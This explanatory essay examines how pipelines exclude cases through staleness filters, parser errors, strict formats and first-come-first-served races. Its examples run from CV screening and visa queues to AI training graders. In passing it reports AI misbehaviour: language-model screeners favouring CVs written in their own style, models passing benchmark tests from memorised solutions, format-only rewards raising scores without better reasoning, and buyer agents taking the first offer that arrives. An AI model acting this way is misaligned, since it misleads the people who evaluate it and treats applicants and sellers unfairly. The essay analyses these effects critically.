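In the first column, discarding by age gave a lower test score than waiting for every rollout, even though the model earned more reward late in training. We would expect this if the filter had made the training questions easier, since a model earns more reward on easier questions. Li and colleagues call this bias "potential". In the second column, discarding by age did slightly better than waiting, and in both columns it did much better than no filter. If the filter does favour easy questions, the harm is smaller than the benefit of fresher data.

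Their correction counts all the time a finished rollout spends waiting, but discounts its running time if the updated model would still have been likely to write the same text. This added 2.1 points in both settings, though variation between training runs could explain some of the gain. Each update took about 28 seconds, compared with 26.5 for the simpler filter and 97 for waiting. Pipelines can also discard less. *APRIL* (2025), for example, keeps unfinished rollouts and resumes them later.

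### Phones that train a shared model

Engineers met the same problem earlier in *federated learning*, which trains a shared model on many people's phones without collecting their data. A server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes, which the server combines before the next round. An old phone or a poor connection can delay the whole round, so the server may end the round at a set time or use *over-selection*, which means selecting more phones than it needs, typically about 30% more, and ignoring the last to respond.

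When a system ignores a phone's update, it ignores the owner's data for that round, and a slow phone will probably be slow again in the next one. *Papaya* (2021), which describes a large federated learning system, found that over-selection, which discards the slowest phones' updates, lowered the model's quality by 6% overall but by 50% for phones with more training examples. Those phones have more work to do before they can report, so the people who supplied the most data were especially likely to lose their influence on the model.

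A phone's slowness may also be related to other characteristics of its owner. *Learning from straggler clients in federated learning* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of a speech recognition model that makes more mistakes with some dialects because their speakers' phones report late. *FedSS* (2022) points out that servers often exclude slow phones before training starts by choosing phones based on their connection and hardware.

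Waiting for every phone would remove the bias from over-selection, but it made Papaya's training ten times slower. Asynchronous training lets phones report whenever they finish. In *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (2021), the server collects updates in a buffer and changes the model each time the buffer fills, so a late update goes into a later change instead of being discarded. In simulations, this method kept the phones with large datasets that over-selection had dropped, and it still trained 25–41% faster. In Papaya, too, the mix of phones in asynchronous training closely matched the mix when the server waited for every phone.

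Late updates cause problems here too, because a slow phone has trained an old version of the model. Such updates can make training unstable, according to *Federated Learning for Computationally-Constrained Heterogeneous Devices* (2023), a survey of the field. Phones that never report contribute nothing to the model. *Asynchronous Online Federated Learning for Edge Devices with Non-IID Data* (2019) kept a growing share of devices from reporting and tested the resulting models on data from all of them. With the standard method, performance fell as more devices were missing, but with the paper's asynchronous method it held steady until about 40% were missing.

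## Format rules: rejecting what the machine cannot read

Pipelines also drop cases that arrive on time but in a form the software can't read. The first step is often a *parser*, a program that turns a document into *fields*, such as a name, an employer or a start date, that other software can search and compare. When the parser can't find a value, it typically leaves the field blank. A later rule may then treat the blank as a fact about the person, for example by processing a job with no date as if the person never held it.

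### From page layout to employment gap

Suppose a cook worked at one restaurant from March 2019 to June 2021, moved to another in July 2021 and still works there in December 2026. Her CV is a PDF with job titles in one column and dates in another. A PDF stores pieces of text and their positions on the page, but not necessarily their reading order, so the parser has to infer it. In this example, it reads the first job correctly but misses the dates of the second.

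| On the page | In the database |
|---|---|
| Cook, March 2019 – June 2021 | Cook, start 2019-03, end 2021-06 |
| Head cook, July 2021 – present | Head cook, start blank, end blank |

The employer's software then rejects anyone whose latest recorded job ended more than six months ago. It calculates a gap of about five and a half years for the cook, although she has never been out of work.

Her file passes the format check with a damaged field, and a later check rejects her for her work history. The employer's records show her as an unsuitable candidate and don't show that the software misread her CV. If the software had refused to open the file, the employer could have counted the refusal.

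These errors are more likely for people who have had more jobs, so the number of past jobs becomes a de facto criterion. Suppose a parser reads each date correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. Someone with one past job has two dates on the CV and a 4% chance of at least one error, while someone with five has ten dates and an 18% chance.

### What employers said about their filters

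Rules about employment gaps were already common before language models began screening CVs. *Hidden Workers* (Fuller, Raman and colleagues, 2021), a report from Harvard Business School and Accenture, surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, Britain and Germany in January and February 2020. Among employers that used recruitment software to rank or filter candidates for middle-skills jobs, which usually don't need a degree, 48% filtered out people with gaps of more than six months because they believed that people with recent experience had better skills. The filter can't distinguish someone who lost touch with the trade from someone who nursed a sick parent or moved for a spouse's military posting.

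*Hidden Workers* puts this at almost half the companies surveyed, which is too high. Only 63% of the employers used such software, and 94% of those used it to rank or filter middle-skills candidates. So roughly 28% of all the employers applied the gap filter (0.63 × 0.94 × 0.48).

The best-known finding comes from Fuller and colleagues, who asked employers with recruitment software whether it filtered out people who could do the job but didn't fit the exact criteria in the job description. For high-skills jobs 88% said yes, and for middle-skills jobs 94%. Those totals include everyone who answered "sometimes", so they show that employers knew about the problem but not how many people it affected. The question also covered filters that worked exactly as the employer had set them up, and Fuller and colleagues didn't ask how often the software misread a CV.

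Some of the criteria were probably left over from earlier searches. When advertising a middle-skills job, 72% of employers reused the existing posting or changed it only slightly, so requirements accumulated.

The Harvard Gazette (2021) widely publicized the report's estimate of 27 million "hidden" workers in the United States, and said their applications usually go straight to the rejection pile. About 17 million of these workers already had part-time jobs and some of the rest weren't looking for work, so the estimate isn't a count of people whom software rejected.

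### Does software reject most CVs unread?

Career advice often includes the unsupported claim that software rejects 75% of CVs before anyone sees them. The Interview Guys' *The ATS Resume Rejection Myth* traces the figure to a 2012 sales pitch by Preptel, a company that sold CV improvement services and closed the next year without publishing any method.

The evidence against it is also thin. Enhancv, which sells CV-writing tools, interviewed 25 US recruiters and found only two who let the software reject people automatically because of what their CVs contained. Williams (2025), in *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth*, reported that the recruiters used more than ten systems between them. Even if they were a random sample, two out of 25 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 1% to 26%. Enhancv separately counted the "knockout" rules that reject people who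 are ineligible, for example because they have no right to work in the country.

A CV can go unread without being rejected. Recruiters usually see the highest-ranked candidates first, and Oregon State University's *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025) points out that with hundreds of applicants they may never reach the rest. In *Hidden Workers*, 78% of the business leaders interviewed estimated that filtering eliminated at least half of middle-skills candidates. This estimate is much closer to the popular claim than to Enhancv's finding, but it is also a guess by people who hadn't necessarily checked. Records of which applications a recruiter opened would settle the question, but neither the people who repeat the 75% figure nor those who dispute it have produced any.

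### Language models that read CVs

A language model can read a CV without first sorting it into fields, so it might solve the cook's problem. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether presentation affects screening by language models, using 102 invented candidates for 17 occupations. Each occupation had two qualified candidates, two borderline and two underqualified. The study used five versions of each CV: the original in bullet points, one with padding, one in paragraphs, one in AI-polished prose, and one with the jumbled text that faulty extraction produces. An automatic check discarded any version that changed the candidate's skills or experience.

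Six small open models then scored each CV separately, so a candidate's position in a list couldn't affect the result. The best of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78.1% of pairs. But changing the presentation changed 29.6% of its decisions about which of two candidates was better. Across the six models, the share ranged from 28.5% to 45.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weaker models, jumbled layout changed 47.2% of decisions, AI polish 40.4%, and padding 25.2%.

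These rates overstate the harm somewhat. In three of the 15 possible pairs of the six candidates, both are equally qualified, so a tiny change in score can break a tie without wronging a better candidate. A changed decision can also correct a mistake, and employers may use larger models whose decisions change less easily. But the older method, keyword matching, isn't an attractive alternative. Only about 5% of its decisions changed, but it identified the stronger candidate in fewer than half of the pairs.

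The employer's own formatting matters too. Llama-3.1-8B identified the stronger candidate in only 62.2% of pairs until Chen and Xiao put the same request into the chat format the model was trained on.

Language models also tend to favour their own writing style. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written CVs from before AI writing tools were common. They had several models write a new summary for each CV, then asked each model to choose between its own summary and the human one. After adjusting for measurable writing quality, they put the larger models' bias towards their own summaries at 67% to 82%. These figures are differences between two probabilities, so the 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o means choosing its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The three models compared with human judges consistently chose their own summaries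 even where the judges thought the human one was better.

In a simulation that shortlisted four out of ten CVs, candidates whose summaries the screening model had written were 23–60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written summaries, depending on the occupation. Sales and accounting had some of the largest gaps.

Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 61%. Letting two very small models vote alongside it reduced the bias to 30%. The second result is less impressive than it looks, because two extra voters tossing coins would halve any such bias, in this case to 41%, while making the panel worse at recognising a good candidate. The experiment couldn't test whether the small models also made the panel worse at this, because the two summaries always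 described the same person.

The penalty for writing without AI matters less if every applicant uses AI. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) examined that situation in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. When the screening models saw only the letter, candidates with letters by the most favored model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 0.45 points above average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage for any model's letters fell to 0.12. Letters by two small models that run on an applicant's laptop came last either way.

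Pagan and colleagues tested whether this could lose anyone an interview by giving all 25 of the stronger candidates for a job letters from one model and all 25 of the weaker ones letters from another. In the worst pairing, 1.8 of the stronger 25 lost their places because the models differed. About two more lost their places even when everyone used the same model, so ordinary variation in the scores displaced about as many candidates as the worst mismatch. Real applicants use a mixture of tools, which should make the typical effect smaller. Pagan and colleagues worry that the laptop models represent applicants who can't afford a subscription, but many of those applicants could use a free online chatbot instead.

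The analysis also suggests why some letters win. The models rewarded similarity to the job advertisement far more than any other feature of the writing, and a handful of such features explained nearly all of the preference for particular writers. An employer can therefore monitor the effect without knowing which tool an applicant used. It should test its screening model on the same documents it will use in practice, because adding the CV completely changed the ranking of the screeners by bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from the most biased screener to the least when CVs were included with the letters.

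### Blank boxes, uploads and identity checks

Public agencies have sometimes applied format rules very literally. In late 2019, US Citizenship and Immigration Services began rejecting asylum applications with any blank box, and extended the policy to visa petitions from victims of crime. Catherine Rampell reported in The Washington Post in 2020 that the agency had turned away people who left the middle-name box empty because they had none. It also rejected an application from an eight-year-old who had written "none" under employment but left the dates of employment blank.

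Asylum seekers normally have to apply within a year of arriving, so a returned form could also make them miss the deadline. After applicants sued in *Vangala v. USCIS*, the agency dropped the policy, and in 2021 it agreed to honour the original filing dates of people whose applications it had wrongly rejected. Address boxes cause similar problems for people in shelters, or in rural places where houses have no numbers.

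Upload systems can also reject a document because of its file size or name. HealthCare.gov, where Americans without insurance from an employer can buy it, has limited each file to 10 MB and refused file names that contain a colon, a semicolon or an asterisk. Renaming or shrinking a file takes a minute on a computer, but someone who photographs payslips on an old phone may not know how to do it, and the time they spend finding out counts against any deadline for responding.

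Software may also judge the quality of a photo. In 2020 the BBC ran more than 1,000 photographs of politicians through the British passport service's online photo checker. It rated the photo as poor for 22% of women with dark skin, 14% of women with light skin, 15% of men with dark skin and 9% of men with light skin. Applicants could overrule the checker and submit the photo anyway, so an error inconvenienced them but did not block their application.

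Identity checks often leave less room to object. Many compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Fatima and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people and found that one wrongly rejected about 10.5% of genuine users, with no clear difference between groups. Another rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others. If a benefit programme with 100,000 genuine applicants used the first product, it would turn away about 10,500 of them unless it offered another way to prove who they were. Even without a difference between groups, that product would create a de facto criterion, because not everyone can easily get to an office to show their documents.

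### Correct answers in the wrong form

AI developers depend on parsers to grade a model's work. In mathematics, the grading software usually looks for the final answer in an agreed place, often inside a typesetting command that draws a box around it. This step is called *answer extraction*. If the software can't find or interpret the answer, even a correct solution scores zero.

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems but puts its answer in the box only three-quarters of the time, whether or not the answer is right. A strict grader gives it 45. If the model then learns to use the box every time, its score rises by 15 points even though its mathematics hasn't improved.

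Training can reward format separately from correctness. For mathematics problems, *MC-GRPO* (2026) gives up to 1 point for a correct answer and adds up to 1 point for putting any answer in a box. A wrong answer in a box therefore earns 1 point, the same as a correct answer without a box, provided the grader can still find the unboxed answer. For simpler arithmetic problems, an answer that matches the reference exactly earns more than the same number written in a different form.

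In programming, graders run tests on the model's code instead of extracting an answer, but the tests can require details that nobody asked for. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected working code, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description didn't mention.

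In one of these tasks, the model has to change a program that draws diagrams of code so that it recognises Python's type hints, which are notes about what kind of data a function expects. The tests import a function called get_annotation, but the task description never mentions that name. A working solution that uses a different name fails before the tests can examine it.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, which are the most likely to be faulty. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If an honest solver could pass none of them, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Most of the remaining room for improvement would have been on problems with faulty tests.

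Some models did pass such tests, apparently because the answers were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the software's release notes. Tests that require an unstated name select for models that were trained on the original solution. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

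Five months later OpenAI withdrew that recommendation as well. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which The Stack dates to 8 July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. The causes included overly strict tests and lenient ones that passed incomplete work. Human reviewers thought lenient tests were the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

### Rewarding format alone

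If a model can score better by making its answers easier to find, some apparent gains in reasoning may be gains in formatting. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with several kinds of reward that carried little or no information about the right answer, including one for any response that contained a box. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 13.8 percentage points with this reward, 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers.

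These results depend heavily on the baseline score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, used baselines that were too low, because a better prompt would have raised the original model's score without training. Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* lists a gain of 16.4 points for the format reward, taken from another version of the results, and about zero after adjustment. On this reading, the model could already solve the problems, and training taught it to put its answers where the grader checks for them.

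Formatting can't easily explain the gain from random rewards. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the machine learning conference ICML attributes the gain to how GRPO limits the change each update can make to the model, which tends to strengthen whatever the model already did often. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasoned in the style of computer code, an approach that worked well.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grading errors in training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random rewards and with rewards for wrong answers. It found that on problems the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Checking the Checkers*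 treats the dispute as open. But uninformative rewards mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo2, two other families of models, so the gains don't show that rewarding format generally teaches mathematics.

The same caution applies to *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), which rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the format and length of its answers without checking whether they were right. The model averaged 56.8 on mathematics tests, compared with 53.0 when the reward depended on correctness.

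### The case for strictness, and some repairs

Strict formats prevent mistakes. The date 03/04/2026 means 4 March to an American and 3 April to a Briton, and a form that makes the applicant choose the month from a list removes the ambiguity. A fixed format also allows large numbers of cases to be processed with little human work. A training run may have to grade millions of answers, and expert review is hard to do at that scale. The SWE-bench Verified audit took more than 800 expert reviews for 138 problems. OpenAI now favours some tests that trained people grade, but calls the approach "resource-intensive".

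Loosening a rule can cause new errors, as SWE-bench Pro's lenient tests showed. A parser that fills in missing dates by guesswork could fill the cook's gap correctly and give the next applicant a job that never existed. The most useful kind of tolerance accepts different ways of writing the same thing without inventing anything. *MC-GRPO*, for example, converts mathematical expressions to a standard form before comparing them. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) reports that when the right answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter and the usual method doesn't find one, the grading software for Qwen2.5-Math searches the text for it in a second step.

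When a tolerant parser still can't read a field, the software should record "could not read" instead of a blank and send the case to a person. The gap rule would then apply only to people whose dates the parser had found. Suppose 5% of 10,000 CVs contain a field the parser can't read, and a person needs three minutes to fix each one. The work would take 25 hours, which is manageable for an employer large enough to attract 10,000 applicants but harder for an understaffed benefits office. Cases waiting for review also need protection from any deadline that is still running.

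Applicants can often do the checking themselves. If the application site had shown the cook the extracted dates before she submitted the form, she would have noticed the blanks. A benefits portal can report that a file is too large while the person is still there to replace it. This works only if the message identifies the fault and the applicant keeps the original filing date after correcting it.

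Fuller and colleagues recommend replacing "negative" filters, which exclude people for things such as a gap in employment, with "affirmative" ones that look for the skills the job needs. That would stop employers from rejecting people for gaps, real or apparent, but it wouldn't help an applicant whose skills were in the part of the page the parser missed.

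## First come, first served: when arrival time decides

A complete, readable application that meets every deadline can still fail because the places have run out. Many pipelines handle cases in the order they arrive, so when places are scarce, arrival time decides who gets one.

First come, first served seems neutral for good reasons. It ignores who people are and whom they know, leaves officials little room for favouritism, and lets anyone check the result against arrival times. If there is enough for everyone, it affects only how long people wait. A physical queue is also an ordeal, because waiting takes time. When an online form opens at noon, everyone can turn up then without queuing, and the places go to whoever finishes the form first.

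### From a queue to a race

Suppose a programme has 1,000 places and everyone who applies is eligible. All the applicants open an online form at the same moment. Half belong to a fast group that takes 8 minutes on average to complete it, and half to a slow group that takes 10. In each group the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and speed is unrelated to need.

| Applicants | Refused for being too slow | Time when places run out | Typical gap between finishers at that moment | Slow group's share of places |
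|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | Never | – | 50% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 9.0 minutes | 0.17 seconds | 31% |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | 7.5 minutes | 0.11 seconds | 21% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 6.1 minutes | 0.08 seconds | 13% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 3.8 minutes | 0.05 seconds | 5% |

Eligibility is the only test when there are 1,000 applicants, but with 100,000, success depends almost entirely on speed. The first person to miss out then finishes about a twentieth of a second after the last to succeed, and a slow internet connection can easily cause a longer delay than that.

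The 48-hour interview deadline lets through the same share of the group that tends to reply slowly, however many people apply. When places are first come, first served, the cut-off gets earlier as more people apply, until only unusually fast repliers get in, and few of them come from the slow group.

The average need of the people who get a place is the same in every row. If the programme ranked applicants by a perfect measure of need, the successful ones would be 0.8 standard deviations needier than average with 2,000 applicants, and 2.7 with 100,000. So the scarcer places are, the more a programme loses by ignoring need.

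### Canada: 27,000 forms in under ten minutes

Canada lets citizens and permanent residents sponsor their parents and grandparents to immigrate. The immigration department, IRCC, caps the number of applications it accepts each year to keep a backlog from building up. The backlog peaked at 167,000 people in 2011, according to IRCC's *AGRI* (2020), a briefing on the programme. Under the cap, late applicants are shut out until the next year at the earliest instead of just waiting longer, so everyone has a reason to hurry.

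People sponsoring their parents or grandparents used to hurry to submit applications by courier or mail, which IRCC's *Changes to 2017 Parent and Grandparent Program application intake process* (2016) calls the "January rush". In 2017 and 2018, the department instead chose at random from the more than 90,000 online forms it received each year. Critics accused it of reducing family reunification to a lottery, so it returned to order of arrival for 2019.

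The form opened at noon Eastern time on 28 January 2019, and IRCC accepted the first 27,000 submissions. IRCC's *Interest to sponsor form for 2019 Parents and Grandparents Program available today* (2019) encouraged people to submit it "as quickly as possible". More than 100,000 people opened the form, and the places ran out in less than ten minutes. On average, IRCC accepted more than 45 forms a second.

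Clifford McCarten, an immigration lawyer, said in paNOW's *Online immigrant-sponsor application discriminatory, immigration lawyers say* (2019) that applicants had been told in the instructions to expect the form to take about ten minutes. Anyone who took that long was too late. McCarten and other lawyers argued that the race shut out people with disabilities, slow connections, poor typing or limited English or French. Will Tao, a Vancouver lawyer, pointed out that a mistake on an immigration form can have severe consequences, so people who were unsure of the language had good reason to go slowly. Tao had also heard from people who waited for hours beforehand and never saw the form.

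A spokesman for the immigration minister replied that an initial analysis had found no technical problems and that demand had simply exceeded the number of places. He was right that most people would have missed out under any method. But a random draw among 100,000 people would have given each a 27% chance, whereas someone who needed ten minutes to fill in the form had no chance under first come, first served. The evidence comes from lawyers' accounts, not from a comparison of the people who succeeded with those who didn't, so we don't know how many people missed out because of each disadvantage.

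Some unsuccessful sponsors sued. CIC News' *IRCC ‘quietly’ settled Parents and Grandparents Program lawsuits, CBC reports* (2019) relays a report by the broadcaster CBC that the government secretly let at least 70 potential sponsors apply in exchange for dropping two lawsuits. An official told CBC that the government settled because there were few plaintiffs, some of them had disabilities, and a court case could have jeopardised the whole year's intake. In its briefing, IRCC mentions 49 people who went to court in February and withdrew in April, and declines to comment further. The Senate of Canada's *Family Reunification Program* (2019) records that a senator asked for the exact number of places and the government's representative promised to make inquiries.

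Seventy people are about one in a thousand of those who missed out. Going to court had become another way to get a place, and because the case was settled, no judge ruled on whether the race was lawful.

The lottery returned in 2020. This time people had three weeks to submit the form, and IRCC offered paper, Braille and large-print versions to people with disabilities who asked for them (*How will the 2020 Parents and Grandparents Program intake process work?*, 2020).

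### H-2B visas: a queue measured in milliseconds

US employers use H-2B visas to bring in foreign workers for temporary jobs outside farming. The law allows 66,000 a year, 33,000 for each half. An employer first needs a certificate from the Department of Labor and can apply for it no more than 90 days before the job starts. For jobs that start on 1 April, when the second allotment opens, employers can usually apply from 1 January.

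Until 2018 the department sorted applications by day and ignored the hour. On 1 January 2018 it received applications for almost two and a half times as many workers as there were visas. On 17 January it announced that it would release certified applications in order of the day and time of filing. An employer who had filed on the afternoon of 1 January, having had no reason to rush, now ranked behind one who had filed that morning. In June the department announced that it would sort future applications to the millisecond.

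The Department of Labor's *Selection Procedures for Reviewing Applications Filed by Employers Seeking Temporary Employment* (2019) gives figures for the filing seasons before and after that announcement.

| | January 2018 | January 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | About 4,498 | About 5,276 |
| Workers requested | 81,008 | More than 96,400 |
| Login attempts in the first five minutes | 721 | More than 22,900 |

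Employers asked for about a fifth more workers, but login attempts rose thirtyfold. The extra demand was too small to explain that, so the most likely cause is the new rule, which had made it an advantage to file in the first few seconds. Many of the attempts were probably repeats by the same employers, since there were more than four for every application, although the department describes the increase as 30 times as many users. The system stopped responding, and almost no employer could file.

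The department reopened filing at 2 p.m. on 7 January, still in order of arrival, with 50 servers to share the load. According to the department's account in *DOL Provides H-2B Processing Update on Date/Time Stamps and Outage of iCERT* (American Immigration Lawyers Association, 2019), the software assigned users to servers at random, and users on one route couldn't reach the H-2B forms for about two and a half hours. An employer's place in the queue could therefore depend on which server it got.

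Another 186 applicants submitted the same application more than once, perhaps because they weren't sure the first attempt had worked. Each new submission overwrote the earlier timestamp, which moved the applicant back in the queue. The department restored the original second for 34 of them. The other 152 had resubmitted within the same second and kept the later millisecond. Overwriting a timestamp can lose an applicant a place when a system sorts by millisecond rather than by day.

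For applications filed from 3 July 2019, the department replaced arrival order with random order. It collects applications for three days and assigns a random number to each one with the earliest start date. It then goes down the list until it has enough applications to cover 33,000 workers, and reviews that group before the rest. With 96,400 workers requested, the first group would cover about a third of them. The three-day window also gives employers time to deal with a technical fault or a public holiday, and removes the disadvantage of applying by mail. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists the random order as fully in effect.

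The random number removes the race at midnight on New Year's Day, but speed still matters later in the process. Employers must try to recruit US workers and report the results, and the department processes these reports in order of the day they arrive. Each employer then has to petition the immigration service for the visas.

### AI buyers that take the first offer

The order in which proposals arrive can also decide which business wins a sale. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which AI agents buy from other AI agents. A customer's agent searches for a restaurant or contractor and messages some of the businesses it finds. Their agents reply with proposals, and the customer's agent accepts one by paying.

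*Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own summary of the research, gives the share of purchases that went to the first, second and third proposals to arrive.

| Customer's model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

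Bansal and colleagues report that first proposals won 60–100% of the time, and describe this as a 10–30-fold advantage for the business that responds first. At least one result falls below that range. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. All these percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably rests on about 15 purchases, which is enough to show a strong preference for the first proposal but too few to measure the ratio precisely.

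Bansal and colleagues also say that the agents put response speed ahead of quality, but this is harder to establish. An agent loses nothing by taking the first of three equally good proposals, and the experiment doesn't show how often a later one was better. A separate test is more worrying. When agents could see 100 search results instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted their early, poor offers, but the longer lists may instead have confused the models.

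The preference for early proposals isn't a general preference for whatever comes first. When search results listed three identical businesses in varying order, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each almost equally often. The small Qwen3-4B had a severe bias towards the business listed last.

The way the marketplace delivers proposals probably explains much of the difference. According to Microsoft's *Marketplace Protocol*, search results arrive together, but proposals arrive one by one and agents check for them periodically. An agent that checks early may find a single proposal and have to choose between buying and waiting, with no second proposal to compare. The model is also part of the cause, because it could have waited.

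Waiting for more offers isn't always worth it, though. If prices are spread evenly between $8 and $12, the first offer costs $10 on average and the cheapest of three costs $9. A customer should wait for all three only if the delay costs less than a dollar.

Researchers could separate the two causes by running the same models on the same proposals, delivered one by one in half the trials and together in the other half. Research with 2026 models has mostly tested options shown together. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models a choice of hotels and repeated each choice with the order swapped. Five small models picked the first hotel 88–100% of the time, regardless of what it offered. None of the other 23, which include GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, picked the first hotel more than 81% of the time, and the more capable ones chose consistently by price and quality.

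Other shopping tests found more bias. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers strongly tend to favour the first option, and *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a benchmark in which agents running on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini chose products from the top half of the display 77% of the time. Showing offers together therefore lets an agent compare them, but their position can still bias its choice. None of these studies repeats the Magentic experiment with proposals arriving one by one, so it isn't clear whether the newest models would be more likely to wait for later proposals.

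Moving first can also affect prices. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer in a simulated market anchored later ones, even those from traders on the opposite side who had not yet made an offer.

### Paying for speed

When speed wins places, people and firms spend money to be faster. In Canada's old January rush, a family could pay for a courier, and paNOW reports that before 2017 families who could afford expensive immigration lawyers had better odds. In a physical queue, people can pay someone to stand in line for them. Online, a bot can fill in a form faster than anyone can type, so in 2019 IRCC used features meant to block automated submissions. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses selling to AI agents may gain more from faster replies than from better products. A business could send a careless proposal just to be first.

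Much of this spending cancels out. Imagine ten equally fast firms competing every month for a $10,000 contract that goes to whoever replies first. Each wins one month in ten and makes $1,000 a month on average. If one firm spends $500 a month on faster software, it wins every time until the other nine do the same. Each firm then wins one month in ten again but averages only $500 a month. Together they spend $5,000 a month, and the customer gets the same work a fraction of a second sooner. A firm that stops paying while the others continue loses every contract.

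The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim described an arms race of this kind on financial exchanges in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Exchanges usually process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Say a trading firm is offering a share at $10.00 when public news makes it worth $10.05. The firm tries to withdraw its offer, and other traders try to buy before it can. They all learn the news at the same moment, but the exchange has to process one message first, so a tiny advantage in speed is worth five cents a share. Budish and colleagues found that competition had raised the speed traders needed to profit from these opportunities but hadn't removed them.

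### Collecting requests before choosing

Their remedy is to collect orders over a short interval, such as 100 milliseconds, and treat them all as simultaneous. At the end of each interval the exchange holds an auction in which all trades happen at a single price. Traders who want the $10.00 share must now outbid one another, which pushes the price towards $10.05, and the firm has time to withdraw its offer. Being a millisecond faster helps only if the news breaks so late in the interval that the faster message arrives before the auction and the slower one doesn't. If news is equally likely at any moment, that happens about once in a hundred times with a 100-millisecond interval.

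Requests collected in one interval form a *batch*, and the system still needs a rule for choosing among them. Exchanges can use price, and the Department of Labor uses random numbers. A marketplace for AI agents can let the buyer compare offers on their merits. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), four merchants bid simultaneously in each round without seeing one another's offers, and the customer picks the offer that suits it best, so replying faster gives no advantage. The Magentic marketplace could get a similar effect by holding proposals for half a minute and then delivering them together. Shuffling them first would at least give each seller an equal chance of benefiting from any bias towards the top of the list.

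The interval has to be long enough that ordinary differences in speed do not matter. In the form example, 20 minutes would let practically everyone in both groups finish. But someone who is at work at noon, or who needs help with the language, may need several days. The interval also ends in a deadline, so it has the same problems as any other response window.

Batching also delays decisions. A tenth of a second makes no difference to a long-term investor, and three days make little difference to an employer whose jobs start in three months. But a shelter can't hold requests until Friday when people need a bed tonight.

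### Lotteries and ranking by need

A lottery gives everyone in the batch the same chance, so it favours no attribute except by luck. People gain nothing by being faster, although organisers have to prevent multiple entries. A lottery does not account for need or time already spent waiting.

Canada's 2020 lottery for sponsoring parents and grandparents attracted more than 200,000 forms, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note*. IRCC's *Government of Canada announces details for opening of 2020 Parents and Grandparents* (2020) gives the limit as 10,000 applications, so each entrant had a chance of about 5%. If the odds stayed the same, 60% of entrants would still be waiting after ten draws. CP24's *Is Canada's parents and grandparents sponsorship program working?* (2025) describes Maria Torres, a pharmacy assistant in Ottawa who had waited ten years to sponsor her widowed mother. In 2025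 she was still hoping for an invitation based on the form she had submitted for the 2020 intake.

An extra ticket for each unsuccessful draw would give people like Torres better odds without bringing back the race to apply first. It wouldn't shorten the average wait, which depends on the number of places. In July 2026 Canada announced it would accept no new applications that year. Ritchie (2026), in *Canada pauses applications for parent, grandparent immigration sponsorship program*, reports that 60,500 were already in progress, with waits of around 33 months, or up to 66 in Quebec.

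Ranking by need applies the stated criterion, but only as accurately as the programme can measure need. With four applicants per place, a perfect ranking selects people who are, on average, 1.27 standard deviations needier than the average applicant. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects real need, the figure falls to 0.64. If speed is unrelated to need, first come, first served gives a figure of zero, the same as a lottery.

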